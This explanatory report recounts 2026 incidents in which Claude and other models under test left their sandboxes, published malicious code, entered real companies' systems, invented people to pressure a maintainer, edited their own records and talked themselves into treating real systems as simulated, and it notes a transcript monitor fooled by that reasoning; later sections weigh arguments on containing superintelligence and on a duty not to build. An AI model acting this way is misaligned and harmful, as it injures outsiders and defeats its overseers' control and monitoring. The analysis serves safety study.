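Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for less than an hour, during which 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them. A second company's precautions then failed too, when one of these firms' scanners leaked its login details and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

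An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for another target and broke into a real company's system. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Shutdown research is mostly about agents that resist being stopped, whereas this model was trying to stop.

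In three of the four incidents, the model got stuck before it looked elsewhere. Giving a stuck model a way to end its task may help a good deal. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction explaining how to end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models arguably had good reason to think that whatever they found was simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

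The diagnosis had begun to change by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems alongside the security failure. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

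Much of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the history. These copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.

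Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

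Reminders about the limits of the task quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time once it had taken three more steps. The whole run had nearly 1,900 steps, so a single instruction at the start would have been a weak safeguard.

The research model stopped within ten actions of recognising the real company in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic now thinks the model's good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

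Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was genuine made almost no difference. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The two diagnoses are therefore hard to separate for Opus 4.7, because a careful model would have checked whether it had permission, though careful testers would also have made that clear in the instructions.

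Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now says it made a mistake by dropping exercises that taught Mythos 5 to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It says this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Anthropic had trained one version with the exercises and one without. It chose the version without them because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse.

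Most of this is Anthropic's account of its own models, and it relies heavily on other AI systems to classify what the models wrote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement to investigate for an initial term of eight weeks, during which Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers will be able to use internal systems much as employees do. METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is separate and more limited. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the risk report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

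### Simulated versions of the incidents

Seven runs are too few for comparing models, so Anthropic built simulations. In the main one, the model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted limits, and an automated examiner tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did anything like fake an identity, plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. A second set of tests used ordinary programming work and measured how often models tried to cross the boundary of their sandbox.

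| Claude model | Runs with severe harm | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did severe harm in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although the older Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures.

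These percentages are probably too high as estimates of ordinary behaviour, since the examiner was trying to provoke the models and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, and it was right, so no real company was harmed. But Mythos 5 reasoned the same way during the real incident, when it was wrong. If a model behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real, its safety depends on its ability to tell real situations from fake ones, and that ability was poor.

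AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar view after running its own simulations of a different incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

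According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Recognising a test could distort the figures in either direction. A model might behave worse because no real people are involved, or better because somebody is watching.

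Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. But another monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model and the monitor failed because of the same bad argument, which makes this a common-cause failure. It also makes the search of 481 million transcripts slightly less reassuring, since Claude did the second stage of the reading, although the search did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

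### Cases at other organisations

AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

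In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. No model escaped from the sandbox. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet to test what they could do under realistic conditions.

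CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The incidents are hard to explain as a stunt to show off the new models' power, as some commentators wondered, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. One report came from AISI, which has no model to sell, and Anthropic admitted that it had made Mythos 5 less safe by dropping part of its training.

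### Configuration or capability

Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The facts support this, since the models left through an open connection and then relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that outside security experts also saw the need for operational controls as the main lesson. Anthropic reviewed recent tests that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems.

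Most of the remedies are ordinary too and require no scientific breakthrough. Anthropic now asks its partners to block internet access by default and to verify this before every test. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, state what is off limits, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A live monitor should end any run that breaks the rules.

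The other reading starts from the fact that people will always make some mistakes like these. Anthropic's review of its own sandbox found no break-outs, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used, luckily without compromising anything outside. The error behind the four incidents persisted for months at two companies whose business is testing dangerous software. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, and AISI that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved.

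A more capable model can cause more harm at the same rate of human error. Suppose one test environment in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake. If a weak model would do harm through that connection one time in 100, one run in 100,000 causes harm. If a stronger model would do so half the time, one run in 2,000 does. To restore the original risk, the staff would have to make one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

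However, capability alone doesn't determine how often a model does harm through an open connection. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable Claude model that Anthropic compared, yet it never tried to cross the boundary in the sandbox tests. Training can make a model less willing to exploit a mistake even as it becomes more able to. The incidents suggest that small errors become much more dangerous when a model is both capable and reckless, and that developers may not know beforehand which of their models are reckless. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal that Mythos 5 was this badly misaligned, which is one reason the company favours slower development.

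Anthropic is probably right that proper configuration would have prevented its own incidents. But someone deciding whether to rely on a container needs to know how often it fails with real staff running it, and "properly configured" excludes misconfiguration, the most common way for it to fail. Misconfiguration also explains the other cases less well. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that really was isolated. AISI could have cut the connection, but that would have made the test less realistic than it wanted. AISI has since concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Its follow-up, AISI (2026), adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

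### Conditions peculiar to these tests

The models ran without some of their usual safeguards, which developers switch off in hacking tests to measure the full extent of a model's skills. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each of its three main incidents, and a single flag is enough to end a session. A member of the public using the same model would have found it much harder to get this far.

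Anthropic and AISI had also told the models to hack something. A model ordered to attack a fictional company can end up in someone else's database just by mistaking its target, which is much less strange than a model getting there while tidying a spreadsheet. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about everyday office work. They are still relevant, because Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in 59% of the simulated programming tasks, which had nothing to do with hacking.

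None of the models was close to superintelligence. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to get its package onto PyPI. A container's failure against these models also doesn't show how it would perform against one that was trying to escape. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide what had happened. But in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after people publicly challenged the malicious code, and one agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge.

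Investigators know about these incidents because the models left full records of what they did. Babcock and colleagues also required a container to keep its test records trustworthy, and in Anthropic's cases this seems to have worked. A model that tampered with its records would be much harder to find, even in a search of 481 million transcripts.

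## Whether containment must fail as models become more capable

The models in the 2026 incidents were far from superintelligent, and most of the containers failed because of ordinary mistakes, which developers can correct. Some researchers think that correcting them only postpones the problem, because a capable enough system would defeat any container people could build. If they are right, the strong version of the argument for restraint becomes much more plausible.

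### Aguirre's five requirements

The physicist Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with powerful technologies, especially AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, lists five things that people need for "meaningful human control" of an AI system:

1. Comprehensibility: they can understand what the system is doing and why.
2. Goal modification: they can change what it aims at.
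3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits on what it does.
4. Decision override: they can veto a particular decision.
5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

Control in this sense is different from alignment. In *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Aguirre points out that parents try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. An employee may disagree with the chief executive about politics and much else and still follow instructions. Aguirre hopes that a superintelligence could be aligned, but thinks people could no more control one than a fern could control General Motors.

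He has three arguments for this. First, control puts people in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects them to lose no matter what constraints they start with. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence's thinking would be too fast, complex and deep for people to direct it meaningfully. Third, the companies building these systems are racing each other, with strong economic reasons to hand decisions over to AI and little reason to accept controls that slow it down.

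Aguirre illustrates the second argument with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a fast-growing company. While the executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. A question that takes the executive an hour to answer holds up the staff for 50 hours. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 435* (2025) how the well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around the executive so that the company can run at its own speed. The executive loses control although nobody has rebelled. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

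Operators can pause an AI system, whereas the executive in the analogy can't pause the company. A program stopped between steps doesn't grow impatient or look for a way around the delay. But pausing takes away most of its speed. As Aguirre says in the interview, a system that has to keep coming back for correction "runs at your speed". Keeping control therefore means giving up most of the speed advantage, and his third argument gives reasons to expect that companies won't do that. Depth is a harder problem than speed, because a pause gives people time to read a plan but not the ability to understand it.

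The five requirements also go well beyond containment, which mainly needs boundaries that hold and a working off switch. Nobody fully understands what happens inside a large model, so today's models arguably fail the first requirement already, yet a model on a disconnected computer still can't send an email. People could therefore lose meaningful control, in Aguirre's sense, of a superintelligence that was still contained.

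In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre says there might in theory be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. He says this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. That is a claim about what developers are likely to do, and it could become false if their priorities changed.

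### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and concludes that the control problem has no solution. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is inadequate when humanity's existence is at stake. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that", and says he is aiming for the mathematical sense.

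Much of Yampolskiy's case is of the second kind. He observes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable, and that computer scientists normally rule out unsolvability before investing in a problem. The lack of a solution after a long search is some evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof. After announcing that the problem is unsolvable, he writes that "we currently don't know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence. The computability theorems don't settle the question either, because they rule out a universal checker, not every possible means of control.

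Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who could control that could control anything easier. This is sensible when looking for a solution, but if the hardest case is hopeless, easier ones may still be manageable. Yampolskiy agrees that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for future work. He adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that will happen only if somebody builds such a system.

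In interviews he compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, breaks this comparison into its premises. AI systems will keep learning, changing and encountering malevolent people. Guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done that with complex software, and there would be no second attempt after an existential disaster.

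Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws of nature. No comparable law forbids a system from staying safe, so the analogy depends on the idea that small risks add up over time. Whether they add up to certain disaster depends on whether they shrink. A constant yearly risk makes disaster almost certain in the end, as it does over many runs of a container. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is at most

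1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

So people could avoid disaster indefinitely without ever reaching zero risk in any year. Halving the risk every year would be extraordinarily difficult, especially as systems became more capable, and Yampolskiy may well be right that nobody will manage it, but that would be a forecast about engineering. It also matters how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy holds that there is no partial safety against existential risks, and by that standard even the 2% would count as failure.

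In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to prove from the definition of superintelligence that humans cannot control one. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. To control it, a human would have to limit what it can do, which Rudnick argues requires being at least as intelligent as it is. A superintelligence controlled by a human would therefore not be a superintelligence, which is a contradiction.

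The whole argument depends on the third step. Rudnick considers a parasitic fungus that makes ants bite onto a leaf high in a tree, where it grows out of their bodies and infects others. The fungus limits the ants despite being less intelligent. Rudnick replies that the premise concerns only superintelligences, so a fungus and an ant can't refute it. This reply protects the premise from the counterexample but leaves little reason to believe it, since the dispute is about whether something less intelligent can limit a superintelligence. A power cut has no intelligence and would limit any system that depended on the electricity.

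### The defender's advantages

The people who build a container make most of the important decisions before the system inside it can act. They choose its hardware, what it can access, how long it runs and who reads its answers. These choices can leave a system with no way to escape, even if it is much cleverer than its designers.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) applies this thought to society as a whole. It argues that the immediate danger depends on how much critical infrastructure an AI system controls, not on how intelligent it is. Gaining intelligence doesn't by itself give a system control of a power grid. Even a system that manipulated people into helping it would have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints, such as a second official's approval. Major experiments and new technologies also take months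 or years, so an intelligence explosion would happen slowly.

The paper concedes that events may still move fast where a system can do all the necessary tests on a computer and take control quickly. It also concedes that its remedies can't stop an agent that gets round the rules before anyone responds and uses its new control at once. Chokepoints help a defender who has time to react, but Aguirre's main worry is that people won't have that time.

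Containment may only need to work for a while. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith argues that limiting what a system can do is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He describes a "sweet spot" of systems that could not disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures, but could still greatly improve civilisation's competence, including at AI safety. Developers could contain these systems and use their work to prepare for more capable ones. He calls this approach one of humanity's most promising paths.

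He expects containment to become much harder beyond that range because of what he calls superhuman strategies. Some are plans that people could not have thought of and so can't block in advance. Others are plans that people can't recognise as dangerous even while a system is carrying them out, so watching the system doesn't help. People would probably need superhuman help to design and guard a container for a superintelligence.

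That help might have to come from another superintelligence. In the earlier essay *Option control*, Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another. If so, the AIs guarding a system could join it in taking over, and the developer would have to prevent them from cooperating. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis "worryingly plausible" but not obviously true. He argues that imperfect containment is worth having even if it is true, because a system with many easy routes to power needs extremely reliable motives to refuse them all, while a system with one difficult route may prefer to cooperate with humans.

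Developers can also build systems that need less containment. In the podcast interview, Aguirre says the danger comes from combining intelligence, generality and autonomy, and suggests building systems that lack at least one of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but only at that task. A self-driving car is autonomous but not very general or intelligent. A personal assistant that helps people choose recipes, among other things, can be general without being as intelligent as a brilliant scientist. Aguirre recommends starting with the problem and asking what sort of AI it needs.

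In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed that a collection of separate AI services could provide general intelligence instead. One service might design a bridge and another check the design, with neither having any long-term goal of its own.

This avoids much of the control problem, but people still act on what a narrow system tells them, and someone can use a service that designs proteins to cause harm. Some abilities may also be hard to develop separately. Aguirre's example is a program that writes good poetry, which would probably need general language ability. And companies can charge more for one system that does everything, so he expects that keeping systems narrow would take government action.

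### What chess can settle

People on both sides of this dispute appeal to chess. The AI-safety educator Robert Miles compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that discussing the details was pointless because the weaker side can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger and amateur player, tested this claim against the chess program Stockfish 14.

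Chess ratings give a player's expected score against an opponent rated *D* points higher as

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

titotal estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which puts his chance in an even game at about one in 1.3 million. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces before the game began.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | titotal's advantage in material | Approximate share of games titotal won |
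|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% |
| Rook | 14% | 2% |

With a queen's advantage he won at the first attempt. He avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points against 30 by the usual piece values, an advantage of 30%. If each side then lost its bishops and knights, worth 12 points, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and fewer pieces would be left to set traps with. Removing tools and connections from an AI's container works in a similar way, because a simpler environment gives a clever opponent less to exploit.

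The rook was worth much less than its place in the table suggests, because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often worn the advantage away. Similarly, a defender's resources matter only if they are ready in time, and a shutdown procedure that takes a week to organise may be ready too late to help.

Stockfish had not been trained to play with missing pieces, however. It looks for the best move against perfect replies, which is little help to a player who is already losing and needs the opponent to make a mistake. Developers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, for handicap games. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reports that a version playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast online games. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player who has occasionally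 faced the version that starts without its queen reports nearly always losing to it. An extra queen was ample for titotal against Stockfish, but it was not enough for this player against a program that had learned to play from behind. Similarly, a container that held earlier models could fail to hold a later one.

Time also matters. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports about 180 very fast handicap games against strong players, in which the chess program Leela won 178 and drew two. Leela did worse in slower games, because extra time helps the weaker player much more. This supports Aguirre's concern about speed and suggests that operators should make a contained system wait for them, even if that has drawbacks.

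Chess is a poor guide to the size of the advantage a defender needs, because both players can see the whole board and neither can invent new pieces or persuade the other's to switch sides. titotal agrees that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in real life. But a rogue system that people discovered early would depend on them for electricity and computers, which is a far larger handicap than a missing queen. Readers of the post objected that a capable system would avoid early discovery. The games refute the claim that the more intelligent side must win from any starting position, but they can't show that developers will start with a large enough advantage.

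### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that if a container is bound to fail eventually, it may be better not to have it at all, even though its protection seems worth having while it lasts.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who is sure of all this should not give her the chalk.

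The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (One definition Cappelen and colleagues offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

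Together these premises imply that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous every year.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that a failure would do 1 unit of damage this year, 2 next year, 4 the year after, and so on. If the chance of failure is 80% each year, the expected damage from the first failure is

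0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 × 4 + … ≈ 1.3.

Safeguards that reduce the yearly chance of failure to 60% raise the expected damage to 3, because the failure comes later on average and the harm from the delay outweighs its benefit.

In one of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider, optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. But if a later failure would be 1,000 times worse than an early one, a safeguard that may only replace the early failure with the later one has to prevent failure for good more than 99.9% of the time to reduce the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can do this, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Using AI to improve safety doesn't reassure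 them, because if its power to protect and its power to harm grow together, a brief lapse in protection becomes more destructive every year.

Mitigators reject the second premise. They accept that the climber will fall, so they put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the net depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. They concede that some measures could both help the climber get higher and limit her fall. She could grab handles fixed to the rock on the way down as well as on the way up, so the higher climb might be the safer one.

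Holists accept that the first failure will be worse, but they also consider everything that follows it. They suggest that people may learn more from a serious failure, that the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm, or that a later disaster may be coming anyway. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be so sure what will happen with AI. An early disaster might prevent a later one, and apparent safety might attract money that brings the later one closer.

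Cappelen and colleagues' argument is weakest against safeguards that stop developers from building more capable models. If a container lets a developer test a dangerous model and then abandon it, it doesn't lead to a more powerful failure, so the third premise is false of it. If the developer instead goes on to the next model because of the test results, the premise is true of the same container. A firm limit on capability would also weaken the premise, because safeguards could not then lead developers to build models above that limit. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, alongside turning away from certain kinds of safety work.

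### The capability range of each argument

Aguirre and Yampolskiy address full superintelligence, and Rudnick's proof by definition applies only to that. None of them shows that a container must fail against a system of roughly human ability. Defenders are in a much better position near that level, because people have a reasonable chance of recognising a dangerous plan. Turchin, too, expected layered safeguards to work only near that level.

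*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose varying degrees of control through the behaviour of AI far below the level of superintelligence. In the 2026 incidents, for example, companies temporarily lost control of the systems that the models entered. But these failures come from open connections, careless permissions and too much delegation, which people know how to correct.

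What happens between these levels is hardest to predict, partly because no single number describes how capable a system is. Mythos 5 was skilled enough to break into a security firm's live database, but it mistook the real internet for a simulation. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes the related point that Stockfish, which is rated more than 800 points above the best human ever, wins without understanding every position better than every person does. Likewise, a system that was ordinary at most things could escape its container if it was superb at finding software flaws or at persuading its gatekeeper.

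How long developers have in this middle range is also disputed. Aguirre expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be much faster than people commonly assume, because even a modestly superhuman system would have several ways to improve itself. If the need for physical experiments slows this self-improvement, developers may have years to rebuild their containers between one level and the next. Otherwise, a container designed and tested for a human-level system could soon hold something far more capable.

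## From unreliable safeguards to a duty not to build

Even if nobody can rely on a container to hold a capable model, we need three more premises to conclude that developers ought not to build one. Fire doors jam and lifeboats leak, but nobody concludes from this that it is wrong to run a hotel or a ferry. The first premise is a moral one about how much risk people may impose on others, and on what terms. The other two are factual claims that no other safeguard, such as alignment, would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that refusing to build would not leave people in greater danger.

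### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Millions of people would find the product useful, but there was some chance that it would try to take over the world and succeed.

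Häggström sees three differences between the cases. You know the chance of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The possible benefits and harms are both far larger with AI, which puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. The driver also asked your permission, whereas Altman has not asked the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's.

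The lack of permission clearly does, but the other two are less clear. An unknown probability could be far below 1% as well as far above it. The example is also persuasive largely because five minutes matter so little. If a relative were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, you might well tell the driver to jump. A developer who expects AI to cure diseases will think this is the better comparison. Häggström replies in effect that the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the intended benefit. That is plausible for a single product, but less obvious for advanced AI as a whole.

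Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small, and that their present tests can't show this. Tests can't cover every situation, and testing a dangerously persuasive model is itself unsafe. A model may also hide its abilities during a test, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that it won't deceive them. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees that they won't kill everyone.

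A similar rule already requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but most software companies face no such requirement. Someone who thinks AI should be treated like other software could accept everything Häggström says about testing and still reject his conclusion, so the burden of proof needs its own moral defence.

### Counting expected deaths

One way to defend a duty not to build is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product.

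Counting future generations makes the expected number of lives lost much larger. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, which raises the expected loss from the same model to ten billion lives. Some of his other estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, are so large that even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe would mean an expected loss of trillions. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war, and Häggström suspects that whenever he crosses a street, his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Anyone who took these calculations literally would therefore have to avoid crossing streets.

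The problem resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs every earthly cost. Decision theorists still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't think they settle the matter.

This worry matters much less when the risk isn't tiny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned, and a 10% chance that containment then fails. The chance of both is

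0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

If the failure has a 2% chance of happening and would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 160 million. Chances of this size are familiar, since the chance of throwing a double six is only a little higher.

A better objection is that anyone who counts the expected deaths from building AI must also count those from not building it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and gives his own as 2%. As Häggström explains, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save people from them. Suppose the other threats carry a 5% chance of extinction, and AI would reduce that to 1%. Adding a 2% risk from AI itself would bring the total to only about 3%, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths ought to build the system.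 But this compares building now with never building. Developers could also build the same system later with better safeguards, though people may lose something by waiting.

Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 of them, since 0.98<sup>35</sup> is just under one half.

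### Consent, rights and driving

If the taxi driver jumped the bridge without asking, he would wrong his passengers even if everyone survived, because their lives were not his to gamble with. Under this argument, a benefit to some people can't cancel out a risk to others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made much the same complaint in a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

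A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, a single objector could block any large project, and technological progress would stop. Majority rule would expose some people to the risk without their agreement. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this would not be informed consent, since individuals could not opt out.

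Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He saw no such election in 2025. Even one that met these conditions would exclude children and citizens of other countries, who would face the same risk.

A right against risk also seems to forbid far too much. Someone who drives to the shops exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without their consent. If imposing a risk without consent is always wrong, then so are driving and using a gas cooker in a block of flats. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A theory of rights needs a threshold below which imposing a risk violates nobody's rights, and it is hard to see how the idea of a right could supply one. Drivers can at least carry insurance to compensate the people they injure, but extinction would leave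 nobody to compensate.

According to threshold views, people have a right only against risks above a certain level. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly one in 40,000, and one careful driver adds only a tiny part of that risk. A threshold could therefore permit ordinary driving and still forbid jumping bridges. Its exact level would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, and that doesn't excuse driving at 200.

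A more serious objection is that many risks below the threshold can add up to one far above it. To avoid this, the threshold has to apply to a whole practice, such as driving or AI development, as well as to each journey or release.

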